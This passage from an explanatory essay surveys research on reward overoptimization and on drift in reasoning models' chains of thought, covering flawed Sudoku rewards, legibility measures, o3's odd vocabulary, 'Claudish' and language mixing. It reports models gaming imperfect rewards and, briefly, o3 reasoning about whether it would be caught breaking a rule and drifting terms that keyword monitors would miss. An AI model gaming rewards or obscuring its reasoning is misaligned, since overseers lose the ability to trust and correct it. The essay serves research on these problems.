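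The gold model only stands in for people and makes its own mistakes, so human ratings might peak earlier than the formula predicts. The overall pattern does not seem to require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. It is less clear how much extra human data would help. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance and that more data improved the results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they did not identify an explicit law for that improvement.

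### Three ways a learned reward goes wrong

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) planted known flaws in a reward's training data. They treated Sudoku as a writing task in which a model received the first part of a completed grid and had to write the remaining numbers. A second model learned from labelled examples to judge whether a grid was valid, and its judgement served as the reward. The researchers could check every grid exactly, which they could not do with summaries.

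| Flaw in the reward's training data | Accuracy of the reward in ordinary tests | Result of training on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, labelled as valid | 99.3% | Reward above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of grids valid |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine | 99.9% | 92.8% of grids without such a repeat still invalid |
| Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | Reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of grids valid |

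The 500 mislabelled grids made up only 0.05% of the data. They were the only grids that ended in 7, so the reward learned that a final 7 meant a valid grid, and soon about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled as valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time. The errors hardly affected imitation but ruined reward training, because it searched for grids that the reward overrated.

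Pang and colleagues found misleading patterns in real data too. They trained a reward on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the wrong words. The experts had accepted 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and after training on this reward more than three quarters of the model's translations contained one. In another run the favoured word was "conduct", which was rare in the annotations and was a sign of good translation only because it was almost always correct in the sentences the experts saw. The model wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

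Gaps in a reward's training data cause similar failures. One reward, which scored whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles, was trained on summaries of at least seven tokens. When a model was trained with this reward, more than 90% of its summaries had at most two tokens, so they contained almost nothing that could be false. In another experiment, the reward was BLEURT, a model trained on expert ratings of translations, very few of which were long or repetitive. BLEURT scores on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, while translations of long passages became more repetitive. During training, long translations received an average BLEURT score of 42.7 if they were very repetitive and 42.3 if they had little repetition.

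### Would more terms solve the problem?

Adding a grammar term to a reward that leaves out grammar often helps. The paper on CLIP rewards trained a classifier to tell human captions from copies with words repeated, removed, inserted or shuffled, and added the classifier's output to the reward. This removed most of the repetition and raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. People preferred the resulting captions to those of the imitation model by 49% to 42%, with the rest tied. However, the added term also lowered the CLIP score and led to fewer correct retrievals.

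Liu and colleagues combined SPICE with CIDEr in equal parts, and the repeated phrases disappeared. They also tried combining seven overlap scores (four versions of BLEU, plus CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE). The model trained on these scored higher on all seven than the one trained on SPICE and CIDEr, but the share of its captions that people rated acceptable was 4 percentage points lower. The seven scores all compare wording with human captions, so they miss many of the same things, while SPICE and CIDEr make up for each other's weaknesses.

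Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot with three combined rewards. One penalised messages likely to bring a dull reply such as "I don't know", and another penalised messages too similar to the same speaker's previous one. The third rewarded replies that fitted the conversation, because the other two could favour ungrammatical or incoherent ones. Human judges preferred the new chatbot to a baseline by 72% to 12% in whole simulated conversations, but by only 40% to 36% for single replies. Some conversations still went round in loops, which the repetition penalty can miss because it compares each message only with the speaker's previous one. Li and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

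A reward with several terms also needs weights, which fix how much of one quality can be traded for another. Li and colleagues gave a weight of 0.25 to each of the two penalties and 0.5 to coherence. A loss of 0.1 in coherence therefore still raised the total reward if one of the other terms gained more than 0.2. People don't judge text with fixed weights like these. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, a rater gave a summary that merely repeated a post's title 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 7 for coherence and 3 for coverage, but only 2 overall. No weighted average of 7, 7 and 3 can be as low as 2. A serious failure in one respect can make the other qualities almost worthless, and a sum of separate terms can't express this.

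It's also hard to judge a term's influence from its weight. The reward for captions was twice the CLIP score plus the grammar score, but the average CLIP score differed by only about 0.1 between the imitation model and the model trained on CLIP alone. That difference changes the reward by 0.2, whereas the grammar score can change it by as much as 1. Liu and colleagues multiplied METEOR by 5 and ROUGE by 2 to put their metrics on a similar scale, but that doesn't make the metrics equally important to a reader. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) avoided a weighted sum by switching between rewards from batch to batch. Its summaries scored higher on all four metrics than those of a model trained on ROUGE alone. But the human raters compared them with an earlier system's summaries, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed the gain over ROUGE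 alone.

Every term added to the reward is also a new measurement that training can exploit. In the translation game, a reward for probable English produced stray quotation marks. A grammar classifier learns only from the kinds of damage its designers have thought of. Pang and colleagues suspect that if they had banned "conduct", their translator would have switched to another word that the reward overrated, perhaps one harder to notice. They also cite a theoretical result that, outside trivial cases, an imperfect reward always ranks some pair of models in the wrong order. The result does not show how easily training would find such a pair, so an imperfect reward could still work well in practice.

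Unlike adding another score, combining a reward with imitation encourages grammar, tone and a sensible length without anyone having to specify them. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on both scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the model trained on the reward alone, but 2.9 points higher on readability. Imitation received only 0.16% of the weight, but this doesn't measure its influence because the two losses are on different scales.

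However, imitation did not make the summaries accurate. The combined version's summary of the article about Jenson Button is in complete sentences, but one of them makes Button a teammate of another driver in the 11 races in Bahrain. The article uses the 11 races to compare two Mercedes drivers, and Button drove for McLaren. Neither overlap with a reference nor imitation directly checks whether such a claim is true. Imitation also requires good examples, which may not exist for a new task or a less widely spoken language.

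### Rubrics and judges that read

Large language models make it possible to describe the desired text in words. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. One version of their reward is

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for our bot might require it to ask for both hats, offer something in return and remain polite. "Hats two me, ball you, please" arguably meets all three. The judge can instead read the whole list and give one overall score, which leaves room to mark down an answer for something the list omits. But this again depends on how well the judge recognises bad text that it has rarely seen.

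Developers now use rubrics to discourage problems subtler than broken grammar. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) lists rules against opening a response with praise for the user's question and against explaining why the response is good. Such remarks could influence a judge without improving the answer. The report acknowledges that its criteria may also favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous.

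Yet a model can stay fluent even when its reward doesn't mention fluency. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions in Norwegian without any human-written Norwegian question-and-answer data. The starting model had already been trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. After a short round of SFT on 1,000 English examples, it generated answers in Norwegian, and a judge model scored them for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. The judge's instructions did not explicitly target fluency, and the judge itself wrote poor Norwegian.

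Five native speakers compared answers to 100 questions. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the reward-trained model to its judge in 91.8% of comparisons. They preferred it in 67.5% of comparisons with a model trained by SFT on answers machine-translated from English into Norwegian. Imitation was worse here because the translated examples were slightly unnatural.

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The judges' fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 out of 100, but the models trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the model it trained was 0.067. In a longer run, fluency stayed at about 93 after the first 50 steps. Samuel and colleagues attribute this to the model training only on its own answers, which were fluent from the start, so nothing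 pushed it towards unnatural Norwegian.

These results count against the idea that training will destroy any quality the reward leaves out. A quality is at risk when sacrificing it raises the score, which apparently was not the case here. But other features of the experiment also favoured fluency. Samuel and colleagues used a KL penalty, so they can't attribute the result entirely to training on the model's own answers. Their automatic scorer was trained on language learners' mistakes and machine translations and might not detect stranger text, although native speakers' ratings support the main result. Answers also had to be intelligible to the judge to be marked correct, so a garbled answer would probably have lost marks, whereas a garbled chain of thought loses none in pure RLVR.

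## How strange is the text of today's reasoning models?

RLVR revived the problem of drift because it does not score the chain of thought, and because a reasoning model, unlike the older dialogue bots, has no partner that must understand what it writes. The Chinese company DeepSeek encountered this problem with R1-Zero, released in January 2025, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without fine-tuning on worked examples. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but DeepSeek's paper describes its reasoning as hard to read and prone to mixing languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on readable reasoning and later added a reward for keeping to one language.

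R1-Zero is closer to a pure case of RLVR than most released models, which also go through rounds of SFT and safety training. But its language mixing is weak evidence of drift unless we know how often the base model mixed languages. Most reports about released models have the same problem, because a strange chain of thought doesn't show which stage of training made it strange.

### Legibility scores that did not hold up

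Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure how illegible 14 models' reasoning was. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each chain of thought, giving higher scores to less legible text. In its main test, R1 answered each of 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark three times. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder.

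R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3. One of R1's chains of thought includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". After such passages, the models wrote perfectly coherent final answers. Jose found that chains of thought were less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained the same way. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible.

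The R1 result turned out to depend on which company hosted the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so many companies host it, and Jose had used one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with another, Novita.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (new run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
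| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three chains of thought in the new run scored as high as 5, and the judge still rated each of them "moderately legible", citing problems such as chemical notation and repetition. Nostalgebraist also found that, on the questions where Jose's chains of thought had averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were incorrect, compared with 48% in the new run.

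The most likely explanation is that Targon had set the model up badly. Both companies apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so the precision alone can't explain the gap. Jose agreed that faulty setups had contaminated the results and that the paper therefore lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said the judge had given inflated scores to some legible but hard-to-follow reasoning.

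Jose's report of coherent final answers fits this explanation less well, because nostalgebraist has seen badly configured servers garble R1's final answers as well as its reasoning. Perhaps a short answer leaves less room for errors to build up, but that is a guess.

The correction also weakens other parts of the paper. If a properly configured R1 is readable, Claude is less of an exception than it seemed. The R1-Zero score may have the same fault, so it can't confirm DeepSeek's description. Jose thinks the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the provider, but isn't confident. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limitations of using a language model as the judge.

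### Can a weaker model follow the reasoning?

Another way to measure legibility is to see whether a reader can use the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They cut each chain of thought off at many points and gave the opening part to a much weaker model, which tried to finish the problem.

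Let μ(x) be the weaker model's accuracy after it has read the first x% of the steps. The main score, which Roytburg and colleagues call transfer utility, is the average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, …, 100. If our bargaining bot writes "Two hats at 3 points make 6, the ball adds 1, so 7", the weaker model can finish the sum after the first few words. If the bot writes "This is an easy one, so 7", the weaker model gets no help until the end.

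| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most capable models produce some of the least useful reasoning for weaker ones, and they report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. This holds for OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, but the next two most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, rank first and third for transfer utility. The correlation between the 12 models' ranks on the two measures is only about −0.17. The results are therefore poor evidence that reasoning becomes harder to follow as models improve.

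The length of the reasoning matters more, with a correlation of 0.68 with transfer utility. Average lengths range from 686 tokens for Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. Correcting for length changes the ranking somewhat, but it remains broadly similar.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weaker models to judge whether a chain of thought was correct. They scored these monitors with F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the monitor flags, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed, a monitor scored 0.846 on DeepSeek-R1, 0.804 on Kimi-K2-Thinking and only 0.470 on GPT-OSS-120B. On the science questions, transfer utility did not predict the monitors' success once the researchers allowed for length. They suggest that small models don't know enough science to check the facts,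 however clearly another model sets them out.

A model will score badly on transfer if it explains everything in a private code, but also if it skips easy steps in perfect English, so a low score doesn't by itself show drift. R1's high rank makes it harder to believe that R1 often reasons in gibberish, because its text helped small models so much. However, the transfer test included only problems that all 12 models had solved, and Jose had found the worst text on hard questions.

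### The vocabulary of o3

Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. The strangest text on record comes from one of these models, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. OpenAI and outside evaluators have published excerpts of its full reasoning.

A small set of words recurs in the models' reasoning, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "parted". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), a post by the blogger 1a3orn, quotes the string "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Elsewhere the same words appear in sentences a reader can still follow. In one of OpenAI's excerpts, o3's reasoning about whether it would be caught breaking a rule includes the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

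Another commenter on the post cites word counts from an earlier study that tested o3 for scheming. There, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The ratio can be this high only because the word is rare in web text. If it appeared there once in ten million words, 60,000 times that rate would be six in every thousand words, which is still far more often than any person would use it. The odd words were also more common on GPQA science questions than in the scheming tests, so the unusual scenarios in those tests can't be the main cause.

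### Words that changed during training

To tell whether reward training produced this vocabulary, we need to compare the same model at different stages of training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this for o3, using versions saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five test scenarios.

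The model rarely used these words early in training. As training went on, it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario, such as whoever or whatever might be checking its work. In a scenario about falsifying a log, for example, "watchers" would mean the people grading the test, not characters in the story.

Part of this trend may come from a change of subject, because the same versions of the model also reasoned more and more about how someone might score or monitor them. A model that thinks about grading more often will write "scoreboard" more often, and will more often mean a grader's scoreboard, even if the word's meaning hasn't changed. The use of "reward" also rose, but a reward for the model's behaviour is an ordinary technical sense of that word. The better evidence of semantic drift is that the model settled on "watchers" and "aggregator" where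 a person would probably write "graders" or "the scoring program".

These changes are small, and a reader could probably guess what "watchers" means, but a monitor that searched for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss a sentence about watchers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find such terms, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to spot.

"Redwood" has moved further from its usual meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong organisation as the source of the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model they studied used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and mentioned it more often than "OpenAI". In some of the tests it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning.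 This resembles how people sometimes use a brand name for a whole class of products, though no community of speakers uses "Redwood" this way.

Safety training may have caused the best-known examples of o3's strange text. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen writes that repetitive strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much less common before safety training, and thinks that this training was largely responsible for them. It included SFT on chains of thought, so a task reward was no longer the only pressure on the text. The explanation surprised Schoen and rests mainly on a few transcripts from before safety training. If it is right, training on correct answers produced the odd vocabulary and the shifts in meaning, while safety training produced much of the degenerate text.

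The earlier text is still hard to read. One reader in the discussion compared it to personal notes in a shorthand that has evolved over time and that nobody else could decipher. Another participant, Nostalgebraist, found it substantially less legible than the reasoning of any other model, including R1-Zero.

### Later models

1a3orn argued at first that newer models write this way less often or not at all. A commenter replied that METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's and contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions". Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 had none of the odd words, though the style still resembled o3's. Schoen says the newer GPT-5 models reason in a tone much closer to a helpful assistant's, and suspects that OpenAI trained them towards it.

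1a3orn then suggested that OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's chains of thought, which would have passed on the vocabulary by imitation. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, "marinade" appears in GPT-5's reasoning because the model copied it from o3, not because of a second case of drift, and the two models shouldn't count as independent evidence.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research found that 0.55% of this coding model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script. The figure was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, so the share was roughly 34 times higher than for GPT-5.

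Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones. This suggests they were not just random noise, and it resembles the way bilingual people swap single words. The foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had fallen into repetitive loops, so the average doesn't describe a typical passage. The count would miss Spanish or German words, which use the Latin alphabet. These figures come from tests of deception and sabotage, so the rate in ordinary programming work could be higher or lower. Since the comparison is between finished models, it can't show whether the task reward caused the increase.

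Claude's reasoning has also become harder to read, according to its developer, Anthropic. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This is much milder than "disclaim disclaim synergy", and dense technical English may not be drift from natural language at all. But it suggests that legible reasoning in one generation of models doesn't guarantee legible reasoning in the next.

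### How representative are the excerpts?

People outside the companies see only a small sample of closed models' reasoning, and odd passages are more likely to be published than dull ones. 1a3orn estimated that readers were seeing perhaps the strangest one in a thousand. After other commenters pointed to the figures for "overshadow" and "Redwood", 1a3orn withdrew the estimate and accepted that the odd words were very common, but still thought that people had chosen the published chains of thought for their strangeness. Schoen replied that the study behind the "overshadow" figure had almost always included randomly selected examples next to any that the researchers had picked.

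The dispute then moved to whether o3 is typical of reasoning models. Nostalgebraist has read the reasoning of many others, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, and reports that all of them write something much closer to ordinary English. Some are more capable than o3 or have probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, o3 is an exception whose style is an accident of how OpenAI trained it. The comparison is one experienced reader's impression, not a measurement, but the new run of Jose's R1 experiment is consistent with it.

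Schoen answers that we can learn little about what reward training does on its own from a finished product's readable reasoning, because the developer may also have trained the model to write readably. R1's developer did this. nostalgebraist reports that Anthropic used to apply reinforcement learning directly to Claude's chain of thought. Anthropic stopped with Claude 4.5, but training for that model and its successors still began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from earlier models. Outsiders don't know whether Gemini and Grok were trained to write readably.

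Nostalgebraist objects that this argument makes the claim impossible to refute, because any illegible model would count as evidence that reward training causes drift, and any legible one could be explained by saying its developer had intervened. The safety training of o3 is the only such intervention we know anything about, and it seems to have made the text less legible.

Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The range of readable models shows that a company can train a strong reasoning model without producing text like o3's. But finding out what would happen if the company did nothing to keep the text readable requires training runs where researchers control every stage.

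### "Claudish"

Users now complain most often about text written for them to read. Many of these complaints are about Claudish, a style that Claude and other coding agents use in sentences such as "Merge is owner-gated". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", packed into very short statements about fairly complicated relationships. Deng built a program that translates Claudish into plainer English, and posts about it have had more than a million views.

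A sentence in this style can be grammatical and still hard to understand. For example, "The files argue back, the talk doesn't" means that written files can contradict what someone says in a conversation. Sometimes the reader lacks context. According to a post on slhck.info (2026), when Claude revises a document, it writes the new text as a refutation of something it never explained, with phrases such as "the prior runs the other way". The reader has to work out what Claude was arguing against.

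Deng points out that most of the expressions already existed in some technical field. Claude is distinctive in how often it uses them and how it combines them. Human usage may also be moving towards Claudish. Deng now catches himself describing things as "byte-identical", and says that other people in the technology industry have picked up such phrases too.

Nobody has established what causes Claudish. The slhck.info post assumes that reinforcement learning is responsible, and says the text reads as if the model's reasoning had spilled over into its answers. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5's reasoning as dense and full of jargon, which may support this idea. But the style could also come from training on large amounts of code and technical writing, from a reward model or rubric that favours dense answers, from a penalty on length, or from imitating the output of earlier models. These explanations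 could all be partly true, and the style itself doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic could narrow them down by giving the same requests to versions of Claude saved before, during and after reinforcement learning and counting the Claudish expressions in their answers.

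## When does training on correct answers cause drift, and when does it not?

Researchers would need access to Anthropic's saved models to count Claudish expressions before and after reinforcement learning. Those outside the AI companies have instead trained small models themselves, so that they know what happened at every stage. The puzzle behind these experiments is that a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in ordinary wording, yet there are good reasons to expect the wording to stay much as it was.

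### Why the wording might barely move

Shenfeld and colleagues found that, for the same gain in accuracy, reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. To find out why, they trained a model on science questions in four ways. Two methods used the model's own responses and two used outside text, and one method in each pair also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own responses changed it much less than the other two, so the difference came from the source of the text rather than from penalising wrong answers.

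The theorem that such training ends at the nearest model that always succeeds assumes that the reward is 1 or 0 and that a mixture of any two possible models is also a possible model. Neural networks don't satisfy the second assumption, and real training runs stop well short of perfect success, so the theorem is only a rough guide to practice.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the stronger claim that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce successful reasoning it was already capable of, an effect researchers call sharpening. They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On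 one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also sampled a trained model's responses to two competition problems, 16 for each, and measured their perplexity under the base model. Their perplexity was about the same as that of the base model's own more predictable responses. We would not expect this if training had pushed the text far from the base model's output.

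However, two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average that can hide a few strange words. Suppose ten words in a 1,000-token response each had a probability of one in a million under the base model. They would raise the perplexity of the whole response by at most 15%, but a reader would notice them at once.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only sharpens a model's existing behaviour. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can do more when the model trains on a planned sequence of problems. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which models developed new behaviour when trained on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

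Building on this dispute, Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift arises on tasks that are new to the model. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, training can reinforce those solutions and their wording. Training on a task the model can't solve has to find new behaviour, some of which will be new ways of using language.

### Three small models and grade-school arithmetic

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller reported a test of this idea on three base models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion. The task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. These problems would be easy for a large model, but for two of the three models they were hard enough to stand in for a new task. Sullivan and Koller trained each model with RLVR, using a variant of GRPO, and separately with SFT on the worked solutions.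 They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for 30 runs in total.

They measured legibility by adapting the test of Roytburg and colleagues. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then guessed the final answer from each fragment without being given the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

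| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

After answering, the base models went on to invent further questions and answer those too. The scoring program took the last answer, so a model could lose the point after solving the problem correctly. Sullivan and Koller add the first two rows together to estimate how often a model could have scored simply by stopping in time. For Qwen the total is 61%, which means about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama's total is only 8% and Gemma's 3%, so both had to learn much more about the task itself.

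The legibility results fit the hypothesis. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, while Qwen's was about equally easy to follow after either. The two methods had produced models of different accuracy, so Sullivan and Koller also compared saved versions with about equal accuracy, and the gaps remained.

The size of the gaps is harder to judge because each figure is the area under a curve across the ten cut-off points. Neighbouring points are probably one unit apart in this calculation, since another of the study's results, 0.56, would otherwise be implausibly large. If so, at a typical cut-off, readers guessed Llama's answers only two to three percentage points less often after RLVR than after SFT.

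The sample texts also suggest mild drift. In one problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The RLVR-trained Llama writes "2 - 25 = 23" and then gives the correct answer, 23. In another case it writes that "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes" for each child. A person can follow both, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in their experiment is as illegible as the worst reasoning from leading models.

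### Is novelty the cause?

Only three models and one dataset support the claim about novelty, and the one model for which the task was familiar was also the only Qwen model. It differed from the others in size, training data and design, and any of these could have kept its reasoning legible. A better test would use the same model and vary how familiar the task is. For example, researchers could train Llama on the arithmetic with SFT before applying RLVR. If novelty is the cause, RLVR should then produce little drift.

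Novelty alone also doesn't explain Gemma's result. Gemma was the worst of the three at the task before training, so it should have drifted most, but its gap was smaller than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller explain that a model that almost never succeeds gets very little signal from the reward, so its weights can't move far. This is plausible, and it would mean that drift is greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where the model's usual approach fails but it succeeds often enough to learn another.

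The legibility scores also compare the RLVR models only with the SFT models, not with the base models. SFT taught the models to write like the people who wrote the GSM8K solutions. The readers may know that style well, because such solutions are common in the data used to train chat models. If SFT made the reasoning easier to follow and RLVR left it unchanged, the gap would still be negative, even though RLVR had caused no drift. Running the same test on the base models' reasoning would help to show how much of the gap comes from each method.

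Chains of thought also score higher on the test if they reach the decisive calculation early. After RLVR, Llama often starts by restating each fact from the problem in a separate sentence. A reader who sees only the first half may have no calculation to work from, even though every sentence is clear. Part of the gap could therefore come from the order of the steps.

Sullivan and Koller's other main finding is that separate runs drift in different directions. They replaced the chat models as readers with the four other runs of the same model trained by the same method. The gap between RLVR and SFT was −0.17 for Llama and −0.09 for Gemma, so RLVR-trained runs understood one another less well than SFT-trained runs did. For Qwen, the gap was +0.56, so RLVR-trained runs understood one another better. With versions of equal accuracy, the gaps were −0.15 for Llama, −0.14 for Gemma and +0.39 for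 Qwen.

Chance drift should give each run different writing habits, which would explain the results for Llama and Gemma. But the chat models also had more trouble following these texts. If all five runs had moved to the same vague style, every reader would have had more trouble, including sibling runs. To show that the runs went in different directions, researchers would need to find that each run follows its own reasoning better than its siblings' reasoning. The reported experiment does not include this comparison.

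### How mixed languages took over

Even sharpening can transform a model's text if the model already has an unusual habit that tends to accompany success. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, examined versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved during GRPO training. Before GRPO, the model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it had learned by imitating R1's output. They gave each version English mathematics problems and separated the responses that mixed English and Chinese from those in one language.

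| Training step | Share of responses that mixed | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise in language mixing to the way GRPO compares each response's score with its group's average. At the start of training, responses that mixed languages scored 0.12 above the average and those in one language scored 0.04 below it, so each update should have favoured mixing.

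The explanation is sound in principle, but the numbers behind it are small. All the percentages and averages in the table fit a sample of 64 responses per version. If that was the sample size, the advantage of mixed responses at step 0 is based on only 16 of them and could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that mixed responses did better in each of the first four versions. At step 1,200 the advantage had reversed, but by then only nine responses were in a single language.

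The table also groups responses differently from GRPO, which compares only responses to the same question. The average in the table appears to cover all the responses from one version of the model, whatever the question. If mixing were more common on easy questions, mixed responses would score higher without being any better. But mixing seems more likely to be common on hard questions. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on logic puzzles and school and university subjects, and found that harder problems generally brought more mixing. If the same is true here, the table understates the advantage of mixed responses.

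The rise also goes well beyond what the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues would lead us to expect. If we treat the scores at step 0 as success rates, about a third of the successful responses were mixed:

0.25 × 0.44 / (0.25 × 0.44 + 0.75 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34.

A model that dropped its failures and kept its successes in their original proportions would therefore mix languages about 34% of the time, not 100%. One possible explanation for the difference is that language switching is a general habit, so an update that makes it more likely on one problem also makes it more likely on all the others. A small advantage can then add up over hundreds of steps, until single-language responses are too rare to recover.

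A response could count as mixed after one switch, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the text was half Chinese. Longer responses also have more opportunities to switch. Much of the mixing that Li and colleagues describe in a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, resembles what bilingual people do. For example, the model uses the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero, perhaps because the Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous. Such switches follow a human pattern, so they don't count as drift. The experiment is more useful for showing how selection can spread any habit that goes with correct answers, including an odd vocabulary.

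The evidence from finished models is less consistent. Li and colleagues tested models on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. The base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages in 14.8% of its responses, which fell to 8.8% after SFT and training on human preferences. QwQ-32B-Preview, which had gone through RLVR, mixed languages in 77.4%. But in DeepSeek's family, the base model mixed languages in 32.2% of responses and R1-Zero in only 10.9%. Li and colleagues discount the base model's figure because that model often rambled about irrelevant things. They also had the models always output the most probable next token, which may have hidden some of R1-Zero's mixing. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary because these models differ in more than one stage of training.

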